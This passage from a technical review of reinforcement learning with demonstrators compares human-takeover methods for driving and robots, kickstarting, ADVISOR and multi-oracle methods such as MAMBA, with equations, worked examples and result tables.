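where a is the action that the car carried out, a_H is the human's action, and I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The target y is the discounted estimate for the next state, plus a bonus for randomness. The second term teaches the critic that the human's action was better than the one it replaced, and the first passes this preference back to earlier states. The car never carried out the rejected action, so no observed outcome supports its estimate, and each replay of the takeover pushes the estimate lower.

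The policy maximises this critic's estimate plus the policy's own entropy, minus the expected penalty for future takeovers. As in EGPO, the human's actions affect the policy only through critics. HACO has no imitation weight to tune, although the balance between the critic's two terms plays a similar role.

### Why takeovers carry a cost

When Li and colleagues removed the takeover cost, the learner drove straight toward the edge of the road and never completed a test. EGPO failed in the same way without its limit on takeovers. These failures follow from the way the critic learns. The person drives well after a takeover, so the critic gives high values to the states just before it, including those on the way to the edge of the road. Both papers instead describe the behavior as the learner abusing its demonstrator.

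A small penalty for each takeover can be enough to correct this. If the penalty in the strip game is 0.1, then under the 50/50 policy a step left from square 1 has a value of 0.9 and a step right has a value of 0.95. From this difference, the learner can learn to avoid the pit without ever falling in.

HACO charges for the difference between the two actions:

cost = 1 − cos(a_L, a_H)

The cosine is 1 when the actions point in the same direction and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the learner accelerates straight ahead at (0, 1) and the person brakes at (0, −1), the cost is 2. If the learner chooses (0.6, 0.8) and the person (0.8, 0.6), the cost is 0.04. The cost applies only at the first step of each takeover.

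Li and colleagues also tried a flat penalty of 1. The learner stayed at its starting point and again never succeeded. They attribute this to human reaction time. By the time a person takes control, the learner may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat penalty discourages the correction. The cosine penalty avoids this problem but ignores the size of an action. A learner that brakes at (0, −0.1) when the person brakes at (0, −1) receives no penalty, although it might still crash. Li and colleagues ran each of these comparisons only once, but EGPO's similar failure appeared across five runs.

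### Collisions during training

With a person as the demonstrator, EGPO reached a test success rate of 0.90 after 15,000 steps, with a total training cost of 6.14, or about six collisions. SAC with an adaptive penalty for collisions needed 185,000 steps to reach 0.94, with a total training cost of 452.5.

The unguided learner had 74 times as many collisions in 12 times as many steps, or about six times as many per step. Much of the reduction in collisions with human guidance therefore came from shorter training. The human-guided run also covers only the early stage, when an unguided learner is probably at its worst, so the per-step difference at that stage may well be larger than sixfold.

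The HACO paper also reports results for other methods that use takeovers. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over and the learner trains on the resulting data by behavior cloning. IWR does the same but gives the takeover data more weight.

| Method | Steps of driving in training | Collisions in training | Per 1,000 steps | Collisions per test episode | Test success |
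|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SAC, adaptive penalty | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| CPO | 1,000,000 | 4,360 | 4.4 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| HG-DAgger | 20,000 | 38 | 1.9 | 2.38 | 0.04 |
| IWR | 20,000 | 77 | 3.9 | 3.39 | 0.64 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

HG-DAgger comes closest to isolating the effect of takeovers. Its training was almost as safe as HACO's, but its finished policy could hardly drive. A low collision count during training therefore doesn't show that the learner has learned anything. The comparison isn't perfect, because HG-DAgger and IWR each ran once and started from a policy cloned from 30,000 recorded steps.

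HACO's learner had between 60 and 90 times fewer collisions in training than the two SAC learners. Without a person, though, it collided about as often as they did, and five times as often as the human driver, who averaged 0.16 collisions per episode. In EGPO's human test, the learner with the adaptive penalty finished slightly safer than EGPO's own learner, with 0.06 collisions per test episode compared with 0.12. The human's presence and the shorter training explain the low collision counts in training better than any special caution in the finished policy does.

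HACO's 30 collisions took place in about 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, with a person watching throughout. Li and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain how this can happen. Let ε be the chance that the person's own action is unsafe, let κ measure how often the person fails to stop an unsafe action, and let K be the size of the range of actions that the person permits. The expected discounted number of failures is then at most

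[ε + κ + γεK/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. (The printed theorem has ε² in the last term, but the preceding step of the proof gives ε.) With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and both error rates at one in a thousand, the bound is 10.1. Only 0.2 of that comes from the two error rates directly, so the bound is too loose to guarantee much safety. It does show that missed takeovers add to the risk however good the person's driving is.

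### An explicit imitation loss

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, came closer to the added loss described earlier. On takeover steps, their policy minimises

−Q(s, π(s)) + λ · [a_H − π(s)]²

For a single human action, the weight is

λ = d^k · (max(exp(Q(s, a_H) − Q(s, π(s))), 1) − 1)

where k is the number of the episode and d is slightly below 1. If the critic rates the human's action below the learner's, λ is 0, as with Nair and colleagues' Q-filter. Otherwise, ignoring the decay, it is about 0.1 when the human's action is better by 0.1, and 1.7 when it is better by 1. An untrained critic can still switch off the loss at the wrong time. But when a person is at the wheel, this only loses a lesson, since the takeover has already prevented the crash.

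Ten licensed drivers supervised reinforcement learning agents in a simulator. Wu and colleagues compared takeovers alone, takeovers with a fixed imitation weight, and takeovers with the adaptive weight. The reward and episode length below are averages over training, and the success rates come from five new traffic scenarios.

| Method | Reward | Steps per episode | Test success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
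| No human | −0.597 | 64.1 | 84.6 |
| Takeovers only | −0.586 | 81.5 | 76.9 |
| Takeovers, fixed weight | −0.550 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
| Takeovers, adaptive weight | −0.488 | 85.1 | 100 |

A collision ended the episode, so longer episodes suggest safer driving. Takeovers alone made episodes 27 per cent longer but hardly changed the reward. Adding the fixed imitation loss improved the reward without lengthening episodes further, and the adaptive loss improved both. This is better evidence for the effect of imitation itself than the HACO table, because people took over in all three human-guided groups. However, the averages include steps when people were driving, and episode length is only a rough substitute for counting collisions.

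In the new scenarios, the learner trained with a fixed imitation weight succeeded less often than the one trained without human guidance. Wu and colleagues suggest that it had copied some undesirable human actions, which fits the bias that a fixed weight causes. The success rates look like fractions of 26 trials. If so, the fixed-weight learner succeeded only five fewer times than the unguided one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

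### When the demonstrator drives badly

EGPO intervenes when the learner acts differently from its demonstrator, so a poor demonstrator also blocks good actions. Peng and colleagues tried demonstrators that succeeded in 60 per cent or 30 per cent of test drives. Weaker demonstrators led to more collisions in training and a worse final policy.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, changed the condition for a takeover. In their method, TS2C, the demonstrator takes over if

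V_D(s) − Q_D(s, a_L) > ε

Here V_D is the return the demonstrator expects if it drives from now on, Q_D is the return it expects if the learner acts once and the demonstrator drives afterwards, and ε is a fixed tolerance. Suppose a cautious demonstrator wants to stay behind a slow car, but the learner starts to overtake. The demonstrator values staying behind at 100 and overtaking at 110. EGPO would probably block the overtaking because the two actions differ. TS2C allows it, but would step in if the demonstrator valued overtaking at only 20.

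The demonstrator also takes over when several estimates of these returns disagree, as in Da Silva and colleagues' method. Like EGPO, TS2C penalises the learner for causing takeovers. The policy otherwise trains with ordinary SAC on all the experience, with no imitation loss or extra term favouring the demonstrator's action.

Xue and colleagues tested good, medium and poor demonstrators in MetaDrive. TS2C learned well with all three and had fewer collisions in training than EGPO. The method lets a learner outperform a mediocre demonstrator, but its safety still depends on the demonstrator. The safety bound they prove includes the demonstrator's own collision cost, although their abstract describes the guarantee as unaffected by the demonstrator's performance. If a demonstrator would probably crash whatever the learner did, V_D and Q_D are both low and differ little, so the demonstrator doesn't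 take over.

The demonstrators in these tests were trained networks whose values could be measured. People make mistakes, and they sometimes step in for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks. All were familiar with remote control, and they tended to take over when progress stalled. The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, according to reference values for each task. A learner that copied every correction with a fixed weight would therefore often replace its own action with one that was no better. A penalty for takeovers would punish slowness as well as danger.

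### Takeovers on physical robots

HIL-SERL, a widely used method for real robots, stores human corrections in two memories, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's own experience. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that training draws equally on both memories, so the scarce but useful corrections appear more often. This gives takeovers more influence without an imitation loss, but it treats good and bad corrections the same.

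Zhao and colleagues' own method, SiLRI, adds an explicit imitation term and adjusts its weight separately for each state. A network learns the average human action and how much the human's actions vary around it. The robot's action has to satisfy

distance from the human average ≤ κ · σ(s)

where σ(s) is the variation in state s and κ is a constant, unrelated to the κ in HACO's bound. If a person picks up an object with movements that vary by 1 mm and κ is 2, the robot can deviate by 2 mm. If the person's movements vary by 5 mm during a precise insertion, it can deviate by 10 mm. The imitation weight rises where the robot exceeds its limit and falls where it doesn't.

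On real robots, this method reached a 90 per cent success rate 18 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL, in at most half the time. It also reached 100 per cent on long tasks that other reinforcement learning methods struggled to complete. These results do not measure damage.

Like ILEED, the method treats consistency as a sign of quality, so it sets a tight limit around a mistake that a person repeats. It can also fail when a person's actions vary. If a person avoids an obstacle by going left half the time and right the other half, the average action leads straight into the obstacle. The limit would be loose there but still centred on that average, which is the worst choice.

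Taking over can also disrupt a robot directly. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, cites earlier work in which mismatches at the moment of takeover made robot hands jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. Its own method treats human corrections as varying in quality because humanoids are hard to operate remotely.

### Human attention and the limits of the evidence

In HACO's main experiment, the person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps but had to watch for all 50 minutes. This was a much better use of time than recording demonstrations, since a clone trained on about an hour of human driving succeeded in only 1 per cent of tests. But supervising a million steps at the same pace would take about 28 hours, so takeovers are practical only if the learner needs little experience or the person can stop watching early.

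Wu and colleagues tested part-time supervision by switching off participants' screens for 70 of every 100 episodes. Human driving fell from 25 to 15 per cent of all steps, the final rewards were similar, and participants reported a lower workload. But nobody could stop a collision in those 70 episodes, so the schedule is poorly suited to preventing harm. HACO's test success fell from 0.83 to about 0.40 when the person intervened less often and drove for longer each time.

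Wu and colleagues concluded that supervisors need no special skill. Learners averaged a reward of −0.21 with supervisors who had practised for 30 minutes and −0.48 with supervisors who hadn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11), but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect. Having a driving licence made no significant difference either. In a simulator, no one is hurt if an unskilled supervisor lets the car crash.

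Wu and colleagues recruited 40 people across their experiments, but the studies that count collisions involved very few. One person took part in each HACO experiment, with three runs of the main test, and EGPO's human test used a single staff member on one map. In these studies, hitting a cone counts the same as hitting another vehicle. A simulated crash puts nobody in danger, so the experiments don't show how quickly or calmly people would react in a moving car. HACO performed worse in CARLA, another simulator, where the learner received the road as images. After 8,000 steps, HACO succeeded in 35 per cent of tests in a new town, the same rate PPO reached after 500,000.

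Rescues also affect the learner's driving style. People usually slow the car down to avoid a crash, and Li and colleagues found that HACO's learners drove slowly and yielded too often at junctions. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adapted the approach to account for the traffic behind the car, adding a penalty for disturbances such as sudden braking.

Some recent methods try to learn more from each takeover. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a robot with a multi-fingered hand learns to predict when a person would take over, much as Saunders and colleagues' classifier learned from human blocking in Atari. The policy can use this prediction as a warning of risk in later training. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. This may reduce the number of corrections a person has to make,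 but a person still has to watch as a safety backstop.

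## Choosing when to copy trained networks and planners

Human drivers get tired, so methods that rely on them have to limit how much attention they require. A trained network or a planner can suggest an action in every state the learner reaches, millions of times, but it is hard to know which suggestions are worth copying. Researchers have adjusted the imitation weight over the course of training, at each update, in each state, and for each of several demonstrators.

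### Kickstarting

A laboratory that designs a new agent usually has older ones that already do the task fairly well. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such agents as demonstrators. At update k, their learner minimises

L = L_RL + λ_k · CE(π_D, π), where CE(π_D, π) = −Σ π_D(a|s) · log π(a|s)

The cross-entropy (CE) uses all of the demonstrator's action probabilities, so it has the same gradient as the forward KL. The learner chooses every action in the environment, and the demonstrator only supplies its action probabilities for the same states. The labels therefore cover states the learner reaches through its own mistakes, as in DAgger. But the demonstrator never takes over, so the first actions come from an untrained policy.

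Schmitt and colleagues set λ_k by *population-based training*. Several learners train in parallel, each with its own imitation weight, learning rate and entropy weight. The program periodically compares each learner with another picked at random. If the other is clearly better, the learner copies its network and settings. Each setting also has a fixed chance of changing slightly at random. An imitation weight that has become too high disappears because the learners that use it fall behind.

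The method was tested on DMLab-30, a suite of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, including mazes, foraging and laser tag. A score of 100 on a task equals human performance, and scores above 100 count as 100 in the average. The demonstrator was a small network that scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames of training. The learner was much larger, with 15 convolutional layers instead of two.

| Imitation weight | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
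|---|---|---|
| No demonstrator | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Population-based training | 39.4 | 56.9 |

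After 1 billion frames, the choice of weight hardly mattered, and every learner with a demonstrator was well ahead of the one without. By the end, the best and worst weights were 20 points apart. The learner with a constant weight finished barely above its demonstrator and about 11 points below the learner trained without one. Learners on two of the slower schedules also finished slightly below the learner trained without a demonstrator, even though they had at least 6 billion frames of training on reward only. Copying for too long apparently harmed learners in ways that later training did not fully reverse.

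Population-based training beat three of the six declining schedules and lost to the other three. Nobody has to know the right schedule beforehand, but the method requires a population of learners. In a real environment, each learner would make its own harmful mistakes before selection removed the bad policies.

In another experiment, each task had its own specialist demonstrator. The learner reached a score of 73.8. It needed 0.85 billion frames to reach 50, compared with 8.14 billion without demonstrators, though these figures don't include the frames used to train the specialists. A learner trained on the imitation loss alone did clearly worse. Giving each specialist its own weight in the imitation loss was hardly better than using one shared weight that changed during training. Researchers have since tried using specialist demonstrators with language models.

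One specialist learned nothing because it had trained on laser tag with a single opponent, which it met too rarely to earn rewards. Its weight quickly fell to 0, and the learner still mastered the task with skills from the specialist for three opponents. This shows that the method can identify a bad demonstrator without being told which one is bad. However, the demonstrator was only incompetent, failure in the game only loses points, and the method had to compare learners that had already copied the demonstrator to different degrees.

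### Gradient similarity

A schedule gives the imitation loss the same weight in every update at a given stage of training. Du and colleagues decide at each update whether to use the auxiliary loss. They compare the gradient g of the main loss with the gradient v of the auxiliary loss:

cos(g, v) = (g · v) / (|g| · |v|)

The update uses g + v when the cosine between the gradients g and v is 0 or more, and g alone when it is negative. A weighted version uses g + v · max(0, cos(g, v)).

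Two of their test functions serve as an example. The main loss, x² + y², is lowest at (0, 0), and the auxiliary loss, (x − 1)² + (y − 1)², is lowest at (1, 1). Training starts at (2, 1), where the main loss is 5, and uses a step size of 0.1.

| Position | Main gradient | Auxiliary gradient | Cosine | Main loss after using both | Main loss after using main only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, 0) | 0.89 | 2.60 | 3.20 |
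| (1.4, 0.8) | (2.8, 1.6) | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.55 | 1.54 | 1.66 |
| (1.04, 0.68) | (2.08, 1.36) | (0.08, −0.64) | −0.44 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

The auxiliary loss speeds up the first two steps. It would slow the third, so the rule drops it, and training then follows the main gradient straight to (0, 0). Adding both gradients at every step would end at (0.5, 0.5), where the main loss is still 0.5. The two gradients are at right angles on the circle whose diameter joins the two optima, so the rule uses the auxiliary loss only outside that circle.

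Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the rule still leads to a local minimum of the main loss. They do not prove that it gets there faster, and they give an example in which it slows training.

In the reinforcement learning experiment, a demonstrator learned in small grid worlds with rewards of 5 and 10, and the rewards of 10 were then removed. The demonstrator kept heading for places that no longer had a reward. Over 1,000 such worlds, a learner that only copied the demonstrator ended with an average return of about 0. A learner trained on reward alone reached slightly more than 1, one trained on the sum of the two losses reached about 1, and one that used the cosine rule reached about 3.

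Another experiment, in the Atari game Breakout, used a suboptimal demonstrator, a network whose training had been stopped early. Learners trained with imitation alone or a fixed sum of both losses improved quickly but levelled off well below plain reinforcement learning. A learner trained with the cosine method improved just as quickly at first, and kept improving after the method switched off the imitation loss because the similarity had fallen below a threshold. In a further test, one learner had to play both Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man with a demonstrator that knew only Breakout. It learned both games with the cosine method, but with a fixed sum it learned one at the expense of the other.

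When the demonstrator was perfect, however, the rule did worse than adding the losses. Du and colleagues attribute this to noise, since they estimated the policy gradient from a single sample. The problem is likely to be worst early in training. If the learner has not yet earned any reward, the policy gradient contains little information about the task, and the sign of its cosine with the imitation gradient is close to random. The rule may then discard about half of the imitation updates when they are the learner's only useful signal, much as a Q-filter does with an untrained critic.

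The rule is also slow to detect a lethal demonstrator, because the policy gradient points away from a lethal action only after the learner has experienced its effect. Du and colleagues suggest a running average of the cosine, which would reduce the noise, but the learner would still need that experience.

### The imitation gap

Even a perfect demonstrator can be a bad one to copy if it sees more than the learner does. For example, a navigation program that computes shortest paths usually has a full map, while the learner may have only a camera image. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the demonstrator's policy and the learner's best imitation of it the *imitation gap*.

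Suppose several situations look the same to the learner. Situation i occurs with probability m_i, and the demonstrator takes action a there with probability π_D(a|i). The learner needs a single policy π for all of them, so its average cloning loss is

−Σ_i m_i Σ_a π_D(a|i) · log π(a) = −Σ_a π̄(a) · log π(a), where π̄(a) = Σ_i m_i · π_D(a|i)

The two sides are equal because π does not depend on i. The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between π̄ and π, which differs from the forward KL only by a constant, so both are lowest when π = π̄. The best clone is therefore the average of what the demonstrator does in all situations that look alike.

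In one of the paper's examples, the learner starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The demonstrator sees the goal and walks straight to it, but the learner sees only one square to each side. Because the demonstrator goes left in half the games and right in the other half, a learner trained to copy it steps left or right at random until it sees an end of the corridor. If the corridor extends 10 squares each way, the learner takes 81 steps on average to see an end and another 10 to reach the goal. A learner that picked a direction and turned back if necessary would need only 19 steps on average.

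Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version with demonstrators that could see different distances. Clones were nearly optimal when their demonstrator saw as far as they did, but did much worse when it saw even a little farther. The largest gaps in viewing distance did not always produce the worst clones.

### Poisoned doors

Averaging only wastes time in the corridor, but in another of the paper's tasks it can make the clone of a safe demonstrator dangerous. The learner chooses one of four doors. Door 1 needs a ten-digit code, the same in every game, and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three doors, one gives a reward of 2 and two are poisoned and give a reward of −2. The order of these three doors changes at random from game to game.

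The demonstrator has access to the good door's location and always opens that door. The learner lacks this information, so after cloning the demonstrator it opens doors 2, 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −0.67. It opens a poisoned door in two games out of three, whereas an untrained policy that picked among all four doors at random would do so in only half its games.

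The learner's best option is to enter the code, which always gives a reward of 1. Each digit is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible codes. A clone that switches to reinforcement learning is unlikely to find the right one, because it has learned not to open door 1.

Adding the imitation loss to the reward loss doesn't solve the problem. Even if the learner already knew the code, the gap Δ between using it and opening a random door would be 1.67. The one-state formula λ/Δ would then give doors 2 to 4 a total probability of 0.6 at an imitation weight λ of 1, so the learner would still open a poisoned door in 40 per cent of games.

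### ADVISOR

Weihs and colleagues' method, *ADVISOR*, copies the demonstrator only where the learner has enough information to do so. It trains an auxiliary policy, π_aux, by imitation alone, using only what the learner can see. The main policy then minimises

L = w(s) · CE(π_D, π) + (1 − w(s)) · L_RL, where w(s) = exp(−α · KL(π_D‖π_aux))

If the auxiliary policy can predict the demonstrator's action, w is close to 1 and the learner mostly imitates. If it can't, w is close to 0 and the learner relies on reward. For a demonstrator that always takes one action a_D in a given state, the weight simplifies to

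w(s) = π_aux(a_D|s)^α

When the demonstrator chooses a door, the auxiliary policy can do no better than assign a probability of 1/3 to each of doors 2 to 4. With α = 4, the lowest value in the paper's search, the weight is (1/3)⁴, or about 0.012. The correct digits of the code never change, so if the demonstrator supplies them once door 1 is open for entry, the auxiliary policy can learn to predict them. If it predicts them with a probability of 0.99, the weight is 0.96. The learner can then copy the code while ignoring the demonstrator's choice of door. In the same calculation as before, the share of games with a poisoned door falls from 40 to about 0.5 per cent.

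The experiments also used grid mazes in which touching lava ends the game. The demonstrator used a full map to follow the shortest path. In one version, it gave random advice within 10 steps of the goal. In two others, the maze was dark until the learner pressed a light switch. The demonstrator never pressed the switch because it did not need light.

The table shows rewards in validation games for the best of 10 randomly chosen settings, estimated from 50 training runs per method. The maximum reward in the mazes is 1.

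| Training | Poisoned doors | Lava | Lava, partly random advice | Lava, light lasts one step | Lava, light stays on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Both, together or in sequence | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Methods using recordings | −0.09 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

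In the ordinary lava maze, ADVISOR made little difference. It helped most in the dark mazes, where every other approach failed. An agent that copies the demonstrator in the dark learns an average of shortest-path moves, any of which may lead into lava. ADVISOR gives these unpredictable moves little weight, so the learner can discover the light switch from reward. Once the light is on, the demonstrator's moves become predictable and worth copying.

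Several of these tasks favour ADVISOR because Weihs and colleagues designed them to have an imitation gap. On more standard tasks, its advantage was less consistent. When the learner had to reach a given point in a simulated house, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.0 per cent for reward alone and 78.2 per cent for a fixed sum of the losses. When the learner had to find a type of object, ADVISOR succeeded about twice as often as reward alone after the first tenth of training, but by the end reward alone did slightly better, at 31.6 per cent compared with 29.9 per cent.

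The weight w measures how predictable the demonstrator is, not how good it is. Random advice near the goal is unpredictable, so ADVISOR ignores it. But if a demonstrator stepped into the lava at the same spot every time, the auxiliary policy would learn to predict that step and w would approach 1. The factor 1 − w would then almost eliminate the reward loss, the only signal that could correct the mistake. Kickstarting would be safer with such a demonstrator because it keeps the reward loss at full strength.

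The weight is also low when the auxiliary policy is untrained, even if it has all the information it needs. An untrained policy with three possible moves gives each a probability of 1/3, which produces the same weight of 0.012 as the poisoned doors. A learner in a lava maze would therefore start with almost no help, when it is most likely to die. Weihs and colleagues also tested versions that avoid this by beginning with pure imitation. They suggest forecasting how well the auxiliary policy will eventually predict the demonstrator, but had not tried it. They report the rewards of trained policies, not how often learners died in lava during training.

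### Several flawed demonstrators

A demonstrator may be good at only one part of a task. In *AC-Teach* (2019), Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues consider sets of demonstrators that are *partial* (useful only in some states), *insufficient* (unable to finish the task even together) or *contradictory* (one undoes another's progress). For a task that involved picking up a cube and placing it on a target, they wrote one program that could only pick and another that could only place.

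At each step, the learner and all the demonstrators propose an action, and the critic estimates the value of each proposal. The critic switches off a random selection of its units each time, so its estimates vary, and they vary more where it is uncertain. The method uses *Thompson sampling*, drawing one version of the critic and picking the proposal that this version rates highest. If one proposal's estimates range from 0.3 to 0.5 and another's from 0 to 0.6, the second is sometimes picked even though its average is lower.

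Changing demonstrators at every step could get the learner nowhere. In one task, a point has to visit four corners of a square, and each demonstrator moves it towards a different corner. Alternating between opposite corners would leave it in the middle. AC-Teach therefore changes demonstrators only if the probability that the new action is better exceeds

β · ψ^t

where t counts the steps since the last change. With β = 0.8 and ψ = 0.99, for illustration, the new action needs a probability of at least 0.8 at first and about 0.65 after 20 steps.

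AC-Teach relies on takeovers and has no imitation loss. The learner trains on the resulting off-policy data. When the only demonstrator on the cube task was a noisy picking program, the learner had to work out placing for itself. It nearly matched a noisy demonstrator for the whole task, while the other methods in the comparison learned nothing. Adding one, two or four demonstrators that acted at random slowed learning, but AC-Teach still did better than the alternatives.

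The critic has to learn that a demonstrator is bad from the results of letting the demonstrator or the learner act. In a dangerous environment, these trials would themselves be harmful exploration. The critic's training target creates another risk. Kurenkov and colleagues calculate this target by assuming that the best available proposal will also control the next step, which makes training more stable. But a state next to a cliff may then look safe because a demonstrator would steer away from the cliff, as happened with the human drivers, even though the finished learner has to act without demonstrators.

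### Better than the best demonstrator

Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, asked what a learner should aim for when no demonstrator is best everywhere. Their baseline is the highest value that any demonstrator achieves from the current state:

f_max(s) = max_k V_k(s)

V_k(s) is the return that demonstrator k would get if it acted alone from state s to the end. The obvious policy, *max-following*, lets the demonstrator with the highest value choose the action and repeats the comparison at the next step. *Max-aggregation* looks one step ahead instead. It chooses the action with the highest

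A_max(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[f_max(s′)] − f_max(s)

where s′ is the next state.

Suppose Anna's program picks up a cube 90 per cent of the time and, once it is holding the cube, places it correctly 20 per cent of the time. Ben's program picks it up 30 per cent of the time and then places it correctly 90 per cent of the time. Each part takes one action, and success is worth 1. At the start, Anna's program is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and Ben's is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Max-following therefore uses Ben's program for both parts and scores 0.27, the same as Ben's program alone. Max-aggregation accounts for the option of switching to Ben's program after Anna's has picked up the cube, so it values Anna's picking action at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and scores 0.81.

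Max-following and max-aggregation are both at least as good as every demonstrator in every state. This is what "better than the best demonstrator" means here, and it is stronger than matching the demonstrator with the highest overall score, but it is only a lower limit. If another way of picking up the cube worked every time, neither policy would necessarily find it. If every demonstrator would crash from a given state, the learner may crash too. Max-aggregation isn't always the better of the two, since Cheng and colleagues construct a task in which max-following does better.

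These results assume that the demonstrators' values are known exactly, but Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, *MAMBA*, has to estimate them. In each episode, the learner acts until a random moment, and then a randomly chosen demonstrator takes over until the end. MAMBA uses the returns to train its estimate of that demonstrator's value. It then updates the learner with an ordinary policy gradient, except that an estimate based on f_max replaces the usual advantage. This update has no cross-entropy term and doesn't require observing the demonstrators' actions.

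In the strip game, a demonstrator that always walks right has a value of 1 on squares 1 to 3. With these values, a step left from square 1 into the pit has an advantage of −1 + 0 − 1 = −2, compared with −0.5 under the untrained policy. A step left from square 2 has an advantage of 0, because the demonstrator could still recover. The learner is therefore penalized heavily for the irreversible mistake but not for the harmless one. Unlike an imitation loss, though, the policy gradient penalizes the step into the pit only after the learner has taken it.

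The guarantee for the learner itself is weaker than the one for the ideal policies. If the demonstrators' values are known, the average return of the policies over N rounds of training equals

f_max + Δ_N − ε − regret/N

Here f_max is averaged over starting states, Δ_N is the gain from looking one step ahead, ε is the loss from a network that cannot represent the ideal policy, and the last term is the loss incurred while learning. The last term shrinks as training continues, so the learner may fall well short of its demonstrators early on. In experiments, MAMBA learned faster than plain policy gradient and than a method that imitated only the best demonstrator. The experiments measured return and did not count harmful acts.

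MAMBA's random choice of demonstrator is also wasteful, and dangerous if one of them is bad. With four demonstrators, the bad one would control the end of about a quarter of the episodes. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) replaced the random choice with active selection, which made learning more efficient.

### Adding the learner to the set

MAMBA keeps comparing the learner with its demonstrators even after the learner has overtaken them. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, fix this by adding the learner to the set:

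f₊(s) = max(V_1(s), …, V_K(s), V_learner(s))

Suppose the current state has a value of 0.2 under the best demonstrator's policy and 0.6 under the learner's. One action leads to a state with a value of 0.7 under the learner's policy but only 0.1 under the best demonstrator's. Another leads to a state with a value of 0.3 under both. Neither action gives an immediate reward.

| Action | Advantage in MAMBA | Advantage with the learner included |
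|---|---|---|
| Towards 0.7 for the learner | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 |
| Towards 0.3 for both | 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 |

MAMBA would push the learner towards the worse action because its demonstrators could not make use of the better one. Including the learner alongside the demonstrators reverses this. Where the learner has the highest value in both the current and the next state, the formula becomes the learner's ordinary advantage and training is plain reinforcement learning. Elsewhere, the demonstrators still guide the learner. The transition to reinforcement learning needs no schedule because it happens in each state when the learner's estimated value overtakes the demonstrators'.

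Liu and colleagues' algorithm, *Robust Policy Improvement*, collects two episodes per round. In the first, the learner starts and a selected member of the set finishes, which improves the estimate of that member's value. In the second, the learner acts alone, and the algorithm uses this episode to update the policy. They report better results than earlier methods on eight simulated control tasks, and prove a lower limit on performance that is at least as good as MAMBA's.

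The method depends on accurate value estimates, and the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If five policies are each worth 0.5 in some state and the estimates have independent errors of about 0.1, the highest estimate will average about 0.62. Such an error could hide a danger in a rarely visited state. The learner also acts alone for a full episode in every round, including the first, so the demonstrators cannot prevent its early accidents in those episodes.

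*TADPO*, the off-road driving method from 2026, applies a similar comparison to single demonstrations. It uses the demonstrator's recorded return, so it doesn't need a value network for each demonstrator.

### Mixing actions

Cao (2025), in *Dynamic Action Interpolation*, argues that much of this machinery is unnecessary. His method leaves the loss unchanged and mixes the two actions in the environment:

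a = (1 − α) · a_D + α · a_L

where a_L is the learner's action and α rises steadily from 0 to 1. At first the demonstrator has full control, and by the end the learner does. If the demonstrator sets a joint's force at 0.8, the learner sets it at 0.2 and α is 0.25, the joint receives 0.65.

Cao compared the method with the same learning algorithm, TD3, without a demonstrator. The method's demonstrator was a clone of a network trained for 500,000 steps. The table shows rewards averaged over six runs on four simulated bodies after 250,000 steps of training.

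| Body | Without demonstrator | With mixed actions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,375 | 6,306 | 87% |
| Ant | 1,930 | 2,896 | 50% |
| Walker2d | 1,732 | 2,986 | 72% |
| Humanoid | 349 | 1,861 | 434% |

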